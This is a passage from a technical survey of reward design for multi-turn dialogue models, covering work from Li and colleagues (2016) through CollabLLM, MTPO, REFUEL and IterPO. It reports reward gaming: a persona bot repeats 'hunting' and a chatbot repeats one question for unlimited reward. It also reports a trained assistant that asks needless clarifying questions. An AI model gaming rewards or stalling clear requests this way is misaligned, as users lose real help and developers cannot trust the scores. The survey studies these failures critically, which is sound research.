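Their full method adds two rewards at every turn. One measures how much the summary helps a second model predict the user's true state. On its own, this could encourage plausible guesses about the user. The other reward discourages them by measuring how much more probable the summary becomes given what came before:

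$$r_{\mathrm{cons}}=\frac{1}{|z_t|}\left[\log q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},\text{latest turn})-\log q(z_t)\right],$$

where $z_t$ is the new summary, $|z_t|$ is its length in tokens, and $q$ is the probability that the second model gives it. Suppose the summary says that the user is vegetarian. If the user has just said so, the latest turn makes this statement much more probable and the reward goes up. If the model made it up, the conversation gives it no such boost.

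Adding this second reward cut the share of claims that contradicted the conversation from 6.48% to 4.27% and nearly doubled the number of supported claims per summary, from 22.0 to 40.3. The full method scored 9.00 on final accuracy, only slightly above the 8.79 from training on final accuracy alone, but satisfaction was 0.35 points higher. Satisfaction was only 0.05 points higher than with no summary. Most of these conversations were short enough for the assistant to manage without a memory. In conversations of ten turns or more, the summaries raised the rating for remembering the user's preferences by 0.30.

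## Hand-written rewards for simulated conversations

Unlike a summary, a casual conversation has no source text to check it against. It also has no task to complete, so anyone who wants to reward good conversation has to decide what makes it good. Before language models could score conversations well, researchers usually did this by hand, listing desirable features such as variety and relevance and writing a formula for each.

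In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used hand-written reward formulas to train two copies of a chatbot that talked to each other.

### Three formulas for a good turn

The chatbot was a small recurrent network. Li and colleagues first trained it with NLL on about 80 million examples from subtitles. Each example was a line of dialogue and the two lines before it. Models trained this way often answered "I don't know", which is common in the data and fits almost any message.

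An earlier remedy, the mutual-information model, generates several replies and favours those that let a second model predict the message being answered. "I don't know" scores poorly because it could answer anything. But when two copies of the model talked to each other, they still ended up repeating themselves. In one conversation, one copy said it was going to the restroom, and from then on both said only "See you later".

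The new reward scored each turn on three features. The first is ease of answering. If $a$ is the new turn,

$$r_1=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s\mid a),$$

where $S$ is a hand-written list of eight dull replies, $N_s$ is the number of tokens in reply $s$, and $p$ is the original NLL-trained model. The reward is high when a dull reply is unlikely to follow. If the tokens of the dull replies have a typical probability of 0.1 after one turn and 0.01 after another, $r_1$ is 2.3 for the first turn and 4.6 for the second.

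The second feature is new information:

$$r_2=-\log\cos(h_{\mathrm{prev}},h_a).$$

Here $h_a$ is the network's vector for the new turn, and $h_{\mathrm{prev}}$ is its vector for the same speaker's previous turn. An exact repeat has a cosine of 1 and a reward of 0, while a cosine of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69. The reward grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero, and it is undefined for a negative cosine.

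A string of random words would differ from the speaker's previous turn and so do well on $r_2$. Li and colleagues therefore added a coherence term to guard against replies that are ungrammatical or irrelevant but earn high rewards:

$$r_3=\frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a\mid p_i,q_i)+\frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{\mathrm{back}}(q_i\mid a),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two preceding turns and $N$ again counts tokens. The first part is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens under the original model. It falls when the reply is garbled or doesn't fit the context. The second part comes from a model trained in reverse, which predicts the previous message from the reply. It falls when the reply is so generic that it could answer anything.

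The total reward is $0.25r_1+0.25r_2+0.5r_3$. Coherence has the largest weight, but it constrains replies fairly loosely. Making dull answers ten times less probable per token adds 0.25 × ln 10 = 0.58 to the reward. The reply's own tokens can become 3.2 times less probable on average before the first part of $r_3$ cancels that gain. A ten-token reply could therefore become 100,000 times less probable as a whole without lowering the total reward.

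Before simulating conversations, Li and colleagues used a policy gradient to train the network to write single replies with high mutual information. They then let two copies talk to each other, starting from a subtitle line that was unlikely to draw a dull answer. The simulations lasted two turns at first and five at most. The network generated five candidate replies at each turn, so there were 3,125 possible conversations after five turns. Each turn received the total reward of its conversation, so its reward also depended on the turns that followed.

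### Better conversations from ordinary replies

The table compares the three models on automatic measures.

| Measure | NLL only | Mutual information | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns before the conversation broke down | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct word pairs per token | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

Human judges compared the new model with the mutual-information model in three ways.

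| What the judges compared | New model better | Old model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole five-turn conversations | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Which single reply is easier to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Overall quality of single replies | 40% | 36% | 24% |

One would expect this pattern from a conversation-level objective. Asked its age, the old model said "I'm 16" and the new one added "why are you asking?". Both answers are acceptable, so a judge who sees only the reply has little reason to prefer either. But the replies differ in how they affect the rest of the conversation, and small differences add up over several turns. If each turn has a 30% chance of ending the conversation with one model and a 20% chance with another, 17% of the first model's conversations continue past five turns, compared with 33% of the second's.

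BLEU should fall for the same reason, since the new training moves probability away from recorded replies that would stall the conversation and towards replies that keep it going. Li and colleagues expected the drop, and it is weak evidence of harm because all three scores are close to zero on a scale of 100 and the new model still scored above the one trained only with NLL. The nearly even vote on single replies is better evidence that fluency and relevance didn't get worse, although the judges didn't rate them separately.

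When conversation length was measured, a conversation ended when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. The reward penalised almost the same things, so the longer conversations are mainly evidence that training raised the reward.

The 72% is more convincing because people made the choice. But they read conversations between two copies of the same model, and nobody chatted with the model. These conversations had the same maximum length as the training simulations. Li and colleagues also didn't remove the three rewards one at a time, so it is unclear which of them helped.

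### Loops and changes of subject

The new model could still get stuck. In one simulated conversation, the speakers cycled through three lines: "Daniel", "How old are you?" and "Twelve. What's your name?". Because two speakers were cycling through three lines, each speaker repeated a line only after six turns of the conversation. The reward $r_2$ compares a turn with that speaker's previous turn, so it did not detect the repetition. The five-turn simulations were also too short for a speaker to complete the cycle.

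Li and colleagues blame the looping on the model's short history, because it chose each reply based only on the last two turns. If the model always picks the reply it rates highest, the conversation must loop as soon as the same two turns recur in the same order. Like the reward, their length measure doesn't detect this loop, and would count it as a conversation that was still going well.

The model also sometimes moved to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition, which they had built into the weights of their reward. Changing the subject is an easy way to avoid repetition, and $r_2$ rewards it as much as a new fact about the old subject. The coherence term should discourage sudden changes, but it covers only the previous two turns, so the conversation can drift far from where it began even if each reply fits the one before it.

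A longer memory would help with both faults. Li and colleagues thought a more basic problem was that no hand-written reward can cover everything that matters in a conversation. They would have preferred rewards from real people.

### Rewarding the same meaning in different words

Later researchers tried other ways to encourage variety without losing relevance. In *A Brief Study on the Effects of Training Generative Dialogue Models*, Parthasarathi, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2021) rewarded replies that meant roughly the same as the recorded one, whatever their wording. For example, if the recorded reply is "you like to travel to Paris ?", then "How about Paris as your destination" means nearly the same thing, but "Would she like to read to me ?" shares more words with it in the same positions.

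Their method samples a reply from the model, averages the vectors of its words, and measures the distance $d$ from the average for the recorded reply. The reward is $-d$. A policy gradient turns it into the loss $L_{\mathrm{sem}}$, and the full loss is

$$L=L_{\mathrm{NLL}}+0.1\,L_{\mathrm{sem}}.$$

Averaging word vectors discards word order. With fixed word vectors, the distance between "the train from London to Cambridge" and "the train from Cambridge to London" is zero, so the model still has to learn which city comes first from the NLL loss.

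Parthasarathi and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on two sets of travel and booking dialogues. On Frames, the smaller set, the added loss lowered BLEU but increased the variety of word pairs. People found the new model's replies more diverse or interesting in 65% of comparisons and less so in 16%. They found them more relevant in 45% and less relevant in 38%, so the extra variety did not appear to reduce relevance.

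The way the researchers chose the models probably exaggerates the gain in variety. They trained each version several times, then picked the NLL model with the best BLEU score and the other model by a measure of distinct word pairs. The three scorers for each example also agreed only slightly more often than by chance.

On MultiWOZ, the larger dataset, the new loss did no better than NLL alone. Parthasarathi and colleagues suggest that frequent phrases keep the model from exploring enough. A word pair from the recorded replies appears 13 times on average in MultiWOZ, compared with 5.4 times in Frames. To increase exploration, they randomly blocked words while the model sampled its replies. This produced new word pairs but also nonsense such as "okay pull d assisting joining botanic gardens".

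Even on Frames, variety and likelihood conflicted during training. New word pairs appeared in bursts, and each burst raised the NLL until the model relearned the grammar around them. The loss also covers only one reply at a time, so unlike the reward of Li and colleagues, it can't favour a reply for the later turns it leads to.

### Staying consistent with a persona

Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, gave fluency its own part of the reward. Their chatbot, based on the first GPT model, played a character described by four or five facts, such as "i 'm 40 years old". A classifier estimated whether a reply $x$ followed from each fact $f$ or contradicted it. The persona reward was

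$$R_1=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{f\in P}\left[p_{\mathrm{entail}}(f,x)-2\,p_{\mathrm{contradict}}(f,x)\right],$$

where $P$ is the set of facts. With five facts, a reply that clearly states one of them earns 0.2, and a reply that clearly contradicts one loses 0.4.

When Mesgar and colleagues trained on this reward alone, a character who liked hunting answered every message with "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting". Another kept saying that he fixed airplanes. They therefore added three more rewards:

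- $R_2$ measures how similar the reply is to the last message.
- $R_3$ is higher when a language model fine-tuned on dialogue finds the reply more probable.
- $R_4$ falls when the reply repeats a word several times in a row.

Used alone, the $R_3$ fluency reward failed in the opposite way. The classifier labeled 99% of the resulting replies as neither following from the character's facts nor contradicting them. Mesgar and colleagues tried about 30 combinations of weights and kept the one whose replies shared the most words with human replies. That combination gave a weight of 0.4 to persona, 0.16 to relevance and 0.22 to each of the other two rewards.

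Seven judges then rated replies to 100 dialogues. The share of replies consistent with the persona rose from 43.7% to 52.7%, and the share contradicting it fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. Plausibility, which covered coherence, grammar and repetition, rose from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5. Perplexity on recorded replies rose slightly, from 21.31 to 22.64, or about 0.06 nats per token. As with the simulated conversations of Li and colleagues, the model predicted recorded text less well, but the judges noticed no loss of quality.

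However, judges counted a reply as consistent only if it related to one of the facts. More than half of the nine-point gain came from fewer neutral replies, not from fewer contradictions. The model had partly learned to mention its persona more often, whether or not the user had asked. When offered friendship, it replied "sure , i am 40 , i can tell you about myself". Because the reward scores one reply at a time, it would not stop the model from repeating its age in every turn.

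Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to whole conversations. They trained the simulated user instead of the assistant, because simulated users often drift out of character. A model playing a depressed patient, for example, may become cheerful after a single reply. One of their three measures compares every turn with all of the same speaker's earlier turns:

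$$C=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(x_i,x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the speaker's $t$-th turn, $T$ is the number of turns, and $J$ is a language model's rating, 1 for consistent and 0 for contradictory. If the fourth of five turns contradicts the first and there are no other contradictions, the score is 3/4. Averaging over the earlier turns instead of taking the minimum would give 0.92, and a single contradiction would lower the score less as the conversation grew longer.

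The other two measures compare each turn with the persona description and check whether the dialogue still supports the right answers to questions about the persona. Abdulhai and colleagues report that training on such measures reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. They measured that reduction with much the same kind of score they used as the reward, although they did check the measures against human judgments. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good conversation, since a patient who gave the same answer every time would get a perfect score for not contradicting earlier turns.

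### Reading the reward from the user's reaction

Li and colleagues wanted real human feedback, but it is expensive if people have to rate every reply. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to infer this feedback from what people typed. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies.

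Their reward combined seven measures with nearly equal weights. Five came from the user's behaviour: positive sentiment, an improvement in mood, laughter, the number of words typed, and the length of the conversation. The other two rewarded the chatbot for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to the user's message.

The length reward shows how hard it is to assign credit by formula. In a conversation of $N$ turns, turn $n$ receives $\gamma^{N-n}N$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the discount used in training, the ninth turn of a ten-turn conversation gets 5 points and the first gets 0.02. Most of the credit therefore goes to the last few turns, which may be the ones that made the user leave.

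Jaques and colleagues trained new chatbots on the saved conversations without simulating any. They used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each possible next token. A version trained with no other constraint produced a question in every turn and filled all 30 available tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Other versions added a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and their replies were more plausible and notably cheerful.

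People who chatted with the bots rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7. The five ratings added up to 11.91 for the unconstrained version and between 13.98 and 14.67 for the versions with the penalty. But according to a footnote, the trained models did not get better quality ratings than the original model, even though users reacted better to them.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with about 45,000 pairs. This time, they first checked which measures were higher for replies that users had upvoted, and found that conversation length was not higher for those replies. The table below compares the original model with the highest-rated version trained on the combined reward.

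| Rating | Original model | Best reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Total of five ratings | 16.03 | 12.18 |
| Fluency | 3.83 | 2.88 |
| Relatedness | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| Diversity | 4.05 | 2.65 |

Users expressed more positive reactions to the trained model but liked it less. Its total score fell by much more than the margins of error, with the largest loss in diversity. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the model settled on a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards. When they trained on one reward at a time, the penalty for repetition did best, with a total of 15.48, which is close to the original model's score but no better.

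In the first experiment, the single rewards had ranked differently, with positive user sentiment first at 15.40, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The model rewarded for getting users to type more also wasn't the best at doing so with new users, so rewarding a model for a human behaviour doesn't guarantee that users will show more of it.

### How many questions are enough

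Most of these rewards assume that more of a desirable feature makes a conversation better. See, Roller and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *What makes a good conversation?*, without using reward training. They labelled the training examples so that they could later set the share of a chatbot's replies that contained questions. They controlled other features by adjusting the chatbot's scores for possible next words as it wrote. More than 100 people chatted with each of the 28 versions for six turns and rated it from 1 to 4.

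| Replies with a question | Engaging | Good listener |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 17.3% | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| 65.7% | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| 79.7% | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 99.5% | 2.84 | 3.18 |

The chatbot rated most engaging asked questions in 65.7% of its replies, far more than the 28.8% in the human conversations it learned from. The one rated the best listener asked them in 48.9%. Neither peak is precise, because individual ratings varied widely. The 65.7% setting beat the 17.3% setting in engagingness by only about one standard error. The drop in listening scores from the 48.9% setting to the 79.7% setting is clearer.

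When nearly every chatbot reply contained a question, only 11.9% of users said it asked too many, so asking users about this would not have revealed the problem. See and colleagues note that the participants' task was to get to know each other, so people may be less patient with questions in other settings.

Other features did more damage when weighted too heavily. A moderate preference for rare words gave an engagingness score of 2.99, but doubling its weight reduced this to 2.40 and lowered fluency from 3.65 to 2.67. Making replies more similar to the user's last message never helped. At the strongest setting tested, engagingness fell from 3.01 to 2.10, and at a similarly strong setting the model answered a question about coffee with a list of drinks.

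Reducing repetition helped most, raising engagingness from 2.35 to 2.89, more than halfway to the human score of 3.31. At the best settings, the model repeated word pairs across turns less often than people do. See and colleagues achieved this without retraining the model, by lowering the scores of words that would repeat earlier text. This suggests a similar adjustment might have achieved part of what Li and colleagues gained from simulated conversations, since their old model often got stuck repeating itself.

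In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot that could earn unlimited reward for asking questions. It talked to a fixed copy of itself for up to three turns each, because longer simulations tended to deteriorate. With a training method that adjusted the probability of each word, the chatbot soon learned to repeat a single question. This version earned more reward than one trained with an alternative method, but it got the lowest human rating of any version, 9.80 for the sum of four ratings from 1 to 7. The alternative method, which also adjusted a vector that the model chose before writing each reply, scored 14.14 with the same question reward.

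People had the longest chats with the bot that repeated its question, even though they could stop after three turns. This is another reason to distrust conversation length as a sign of quality. Saleh and colleagues, however, cite longer chats as evidence that people found their preferred method more engaging.

The question reward was harder to exploit when combined with rewards for positive sentiment, similarity to the user's message, less repetition and less toxic language. The word-level method then scored 13.84, the original model 14.27 and the alternative method 14.49. The difference between the alternative method and the original model is too small to show that training improved the conversations.

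A developer also can't use a fixed reward for every reply with a question to target a moderate number of questions. Used alone, the total reward rises with the share of such replies, so the best share is 100%, or zero if the developer makes the reward a penalty. To target questions in two thirds of replies, the developer has to score the share over the whole conversation and penalise departures in both directions, as the $(N-1)^2$ penalty does in the one-question example.

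## Judging whole conversations with simulated users

A developer who can't write a formula for a good conversation can have a judge read the conversation and score it. Because human judges are expensive, researchers usually prompt a language model with a description of what to look for, or train a reward model on comparisons. Such a judge can detect faults that a formula would miss, such as asking about something the user has already explained. It needs complete conversations, so a user simulator has to supply the user's side.

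### How to simulate a user

In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help with documents, code and maths, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In the writing task, the simulator receives the conversation so far and a finished article representing what the user wants. The assistant is not given this article. The prompt tells the simulator to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. Before each message, the simulator writes down the assistant's current solution and what is still missing from it. It ends the conversation when it is satisfied or decides that the assistant can't help.

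The hidden article makes success measurable, but people who start a blog post rarely have the finished text in mind. The simulator is also prompted to supply details whenever the assistant asks. Asking questions may therefore work better in training than with a person who doesn't know the answer or has lost patience.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to fine-tune a small model on the user's side of existing dialogues, as *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) does. Developers can't change this simulator's behaviour by editing a prompt, and it may react poorly to replies unlike those in its training dialogues.

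*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a single 7-billion-parameter model to play every participant, without a separate simulator. The model learned from all the participants' words, so each participant's conversation partners changed as training went on. GPT-5 scored each participant at the end of a conversation for qualities such as achieving their goal and being believable. In conversations between the trained model and the original, GPT-5 scored the trained model moderately higher on these qualities. The gap was larger on qualities outside the reward, such as willingness to compromise.

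### Scoring a reply by where it leads

CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating what happens after it. Let $h_j$ be the conversation up to and including the user's $j$-th turn, $x_j$ the model's reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation. The multiturn-aware reward is the average final score over the continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(x_j\mid h_j,g)=\mathbb{E}_f\left[R(h_j,x_j,f\mid g)\right].$$

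The score of a conversation $\tau$ has three parts:

$$R(\tau\mid g)=S(\tau,g)-\min(\lambda\,n_\tau,1)+J(\tau).$$

$S$ measures task success, for example whether the final code passes its tests. The second term penalizes $n_\tau$, the number of tokens the user has to read and write. $J$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

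In one CollabLLM example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with a particular software library. The untrained model writes the function immediately, but it also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM first asks which splitting method the user prefers and how to handle errors. Testing the code at this point gives both replies a score of zero, because the first contains wrong code and the second contains none. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the first reply higher. The multiturn-aware reward is much higher for the second, because the user's answers lead to code that works.

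Suppose the question leads to working code in all three simulated continuations, each with 600 tokens and a rating of 0.8. With $\lambda=0.0005$, the value used for code and maths, the question's reward is 1 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5. If the immediate function leads to working code in only one of three continuations, with 800 tokens and a rating of 0.5, its reward is 0.33 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.43.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues simulated three continuations per reply and stopped each after at most two further turns. A reply is therefore not penalised for problems it causes three turns later. The token penalty is also limited, because for code and maths it stops increasing at 2,000 tokens.

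Comparing the rewards of different replies to the same history makes credit assignment easier. To create training data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several replies at each turn and ranked them by reward. The best reply and the first simulated turn after it became part of the history for the next turn. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the best replies, or trained it with DPO on pairs of better and worse ones. In the online versions, Llama then wrote the replies itself and continued to learn from their rewards.

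The table compares the untrained model, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and the version trained with online DPO. Interactivity is a language model's rating, rescaled to 0–100.

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Document interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
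| Maths accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Prompting alone produced more than half of the gain in document BLEU, which is computed against the hidden article. Wu and colleagues tested maths on 200 problems. The trained model solved about 33 of them and the untrained model 22, a difference that chance could explain a good part of.

Wu and colleagues also compared several rewards on the document task. Three scored a reply immediately, using a helpfulness judge, task success alone, or the full formula without any simulated continuation. All three did worse than the look-ahead rewards on BLEU, length and interactivity. Longer look-ahead windows generally did better, and they chose two turns as a compromise between quality and computation. The full formula without look-ahead is the most informative comparison because it contains the same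 three parts as the look-ahead reward.

### Did the conversations get better?

Interactivity rose from 46 to 92 on the document task, but the reward already included a judge's rating of the same quality. The paper's appendix contains only one prompt for judging interactivity, which gives the top mark to an assistant that is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions". Wu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the test judge and don't state whether the reward judge used the same model or wording. Even if the two judges differed, the increase mainly shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise.

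The reward also included task success and length, and the same simulator played the user in training and testing. It is hard to pass a code test without writing better code, but a model can more easily raise its interactivity score by asking more questions, whether or not they help.

The best evidence is therefore a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. They exchanged at least eight messages with it and rated the document from 1 to 10. Among CollabLLM users, 56.9% gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. The abstract's "17.6% increase" in user satisfaction matches this difference in percentage points. With around 60 people per assistant, the difference is about two standard errors. CollabLLM users also finished 10.4% sooner than users of the untrained model and 15.6% sooner than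 users of the prompted one.

These results suggest that the training helped real users, at least with writing. But one participant complained that CollabLLM "asked me to repeat information I had already given it", a fault that a conversation-level reward should prevent. The token penalty discourages it only slightly, since a short repeated question and its answer might add 40 tokens, which is a penalty of 0.004 at the setting for documents.

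Training also made the assistant ask more unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested the coding version on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. They describe accuracy on clear questions as still high and report that the average of the two figures improved. That average gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight. With these figures, the trained model makes the right choice more often than before only if more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

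In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CollabLLM on problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. It was slightly less accurate than its base model, scoring 43.3% against 44.3% in maths and 21.4% against 22.3% in code, although its conversations were shorter. When the whole problem came in one message, its maths accuracy was 75.8%, against 78.2% for the base model. The simulated users volunteered all the information, so a model had little to gain from asking questions. The result shows that learning to ask doesn't necessarily help a model use the information it receives.

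### Comparing two whole conversations

Scores from 0 to 1 are hard to give consistently, and a judge may find it easier to decide which of two conversations is better. Lang and colleagues based their training on such comparisons. Like Wu and colleagues, they object that judging single replies ignores what they lead to.

A preference between conversations doesn't yet give a value to each turn. To get one, they define the value of a reply as the chance that the conversation it leads to will win a comparison:

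$$Q(h,x)=\mathbb{E}\left[P(\tau\succ\tau')\mid h,x\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a conversation that reaches history $h$ and continues with reply $x$, after which the current model writes all later replies. The judge compares it with $\tau'$, a new conversation with the same model from the same initial prompt, and $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers $\tau$. The full definition also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

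The rival starts from the beginning and not from $h$. If an earlier mistake has already ruined a conversation, every reply at that point therefore has a low value, while the best of them still has the highest. The update raises the probability of replies with higher values:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(x\mid h)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x\mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q(h,x)},$$

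where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\alpha$ the pull towards the reference model. Suppose two replies are equally likely under both models and have values of 0.7 and 0.5. With $\eta=1$, their new probabilities are 55% and 45%.

Lang and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to a Nash equilibrium, a model that no other model can beat more than half the time once the penalty is included. This target makes sense even when a judge prefers conversation A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score can represent. The proof assumes exact values for every possible history, but in practice a critic has to estimate them.

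MTPO was tested on a task named Education Dialogue. Gemini wrote conversations between a teacher and a student whose preferred way of learning, such as class discussion, was unknown to the teacher. Two small T5 models learned from these conversations to play the teacher and the student. Gemini Ultra then compared pairs of lessons, and its choices trained the preference model used for MTPO.

The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred lessons by the best version of MTPO, for two sizes of model.

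| Compared with | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the dialogues only | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Reward training on single replies | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| Reward training on whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The range appears because the paper's two figures for that comparison don't add up to 100%. For the single-reply baseline, a judge compared two replies to the same history and tried to account for their effect on the whole conversation. Whole-conversation judgments helped even without MTPO. A model trained on a reward learned from them beat this baseline 54.8% of the time at the smaller size and 82.0% at the larger.

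Another baseline continued each reply into a complete simulated conversation before the judge compared them. According to a smaller judge, this worked no better than comparing the replies directly, and MTPO beat it in 63.4% of comparisons. Lang and colleagues suggest that the simulated conversations reflect how the model behaved before training, so they become misleading as the model changes. CollabLLM's offline versions could have the same problem.

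Gemini Ultra provided both the training preferences and the final results, so the experiment shows which method it rates highest, but not whether students learn more. The prompt even defined a good lesson by qualities "other than" whether the student understood the topic, such as enthusiasm and active participation. The comparison of training methods is still fair, because all the reward-trained models learned from judgments by the same kind of judge.

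In a second task, a car dealer tried to get the highest price from a simulated customer. MTPO reached an average of 58.6 using only preferences between conversations, about the same as the 58.4 from training directly on the price, so preferences lost little information here. The method requires generating two full conversations from the same starting point for every comparison, which is easy with a simulator but slow with real users.

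### Two endings from the same beginning

If two conversations are identical up to turn $h$, the difference in their final rewards can only come from what happened afterwards. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to estimate the value of a reply without training a critic. Its method, REFUEL, has four steps.

1. Let the model talk to a simulated user until a randomly chosen turn.
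2. Sample two replies, $x$ and $x'$, to the same history $h$.
3. Continue both conversations to the end with the current model and the simulated user.
4. Score both conversations and train the model on the difference, $R-R'$.

As in DRIFT, the target is the old model with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and rescaled. If $Q(h,x)$ is now the average final reward after reply $x$, the new model satisfies $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(x\mid h)=\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x\mid h)\,e^{\eta Q(h,x)}/Z(h)$. Taking logarithms gives

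$$Q(h,x)=\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log Z(h)+\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(x\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x\mid h)}\right].$$

The normalising constant $Z(h)$ depends on all possible replies, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for both replies and disappears when one subtracts one equation from the other. The loss is therefore

$$L=\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x'\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x'\mid h)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2.$$

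In the parcel example, suppose that asking for the order number always earns a reward of 1, while guessing earns 1 in a fifth of conversations and 0 in the rest. The reward difference in a single pair is then 1 or 0, but it averages 0.8, which is the value that minimizes a squared loss. If the two options start out equally likely and $\eta=1$, asking ends up $e^{0.8}\approx2.2$ times as likely as guessing, or about 69% against 31%. Unlike DPO, REFUEL uses the size of the reward difference.

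Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user and an existing reward model scoring the result. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's replies above those of the starting model. The first three rows use the method that REFUEL builds on, which has the same form of loss.

| Source of the history | Turns trained | First turn | Fifth turn | Average |
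|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dialogues | last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Recorded dialogues | any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Model's own conversations | last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Model's own conversations (REFUEL) | any turn | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

The first row shows how exposure bias across turns can hurt performance. A model trained to continue recorded dialogues gave better first replies than the starting model, but it lost that advantage by the fifth turn. Training the model on its own conversations and training it on all turns each raised the average by about two and a half points. These differences are modest for a test of 500 conversations. The first-turn result also fell from 60.0% to 55.2%, so some of the improvement in later turns may have come from a trade-off that made the opening reply worse.

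The trained model had a lower average than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 61.2%, but outperformed it by 4.2 points at the fourth turn and 3.2 points at the fifth. The abstract highlights this advantage on long dialogues.

In another experiment, the user's questions came from recorded dialogues and didn't depend on the model's replies. On the UltraInteract dataset, REFUEL beat the starting model in 79.6% of comparisons, while training on only the last turn of the model's own conversations beat it in 73.4%. REFUEL also moved further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 93 instead of 63. On a dataset of ordinary requests for help, the win rates were 82.8% and 80.2%, with divergences of 18 and 16. Gao and colleagues didn't measure fluency separately, so it is unclear whether moving further from the starting model made the text worse.

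REFUEL assumes that one can return to the middle of a conversation and continue it differently. This is easy when a language model plays the user, because it can be given the same history again, but a real customer can't forget the first reply and respond to a second. The method also relies on a reward model that can judge whole conversations, and REFUEL's guarantee covers only strategies whose replies and histories have some chance of appearing in training.

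### Learning the value of a reply from logs

Companies often have many conversations with real users but no good simulator. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to use these conversations with ordinary single-turn training. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) renamed the method IterPO, replaced PPO with GRPO and added experiments.

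The method starts by deploying the current model and recording complete conversations. Each reply is assigned a target, the discounted reward that followed it. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a reply that comes three turns before a deal worth 0.8 gets $0.9^3\times0.8=0.58$. A critic, the value function $Q$, learns to predict these targets from the history and the reply. GRPO then trains the assistant one reply at a time, with the predicted value as the reward. No one has to continue the conversation, because $Q$ estimates the reward that would follow. The improved model is then deployed to collect the next set of conversations.

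Raising the value of single replies improves whole conversations. Suppose that, for every possible history, the new model's replies have at least as high an average value as the old model's. If the new model writes only the first reply and the old model writes the rest, the conversation is at least as good on average as before. The same argument applies when the new model also writes the second reply, then the third, and so on until it writes them all.

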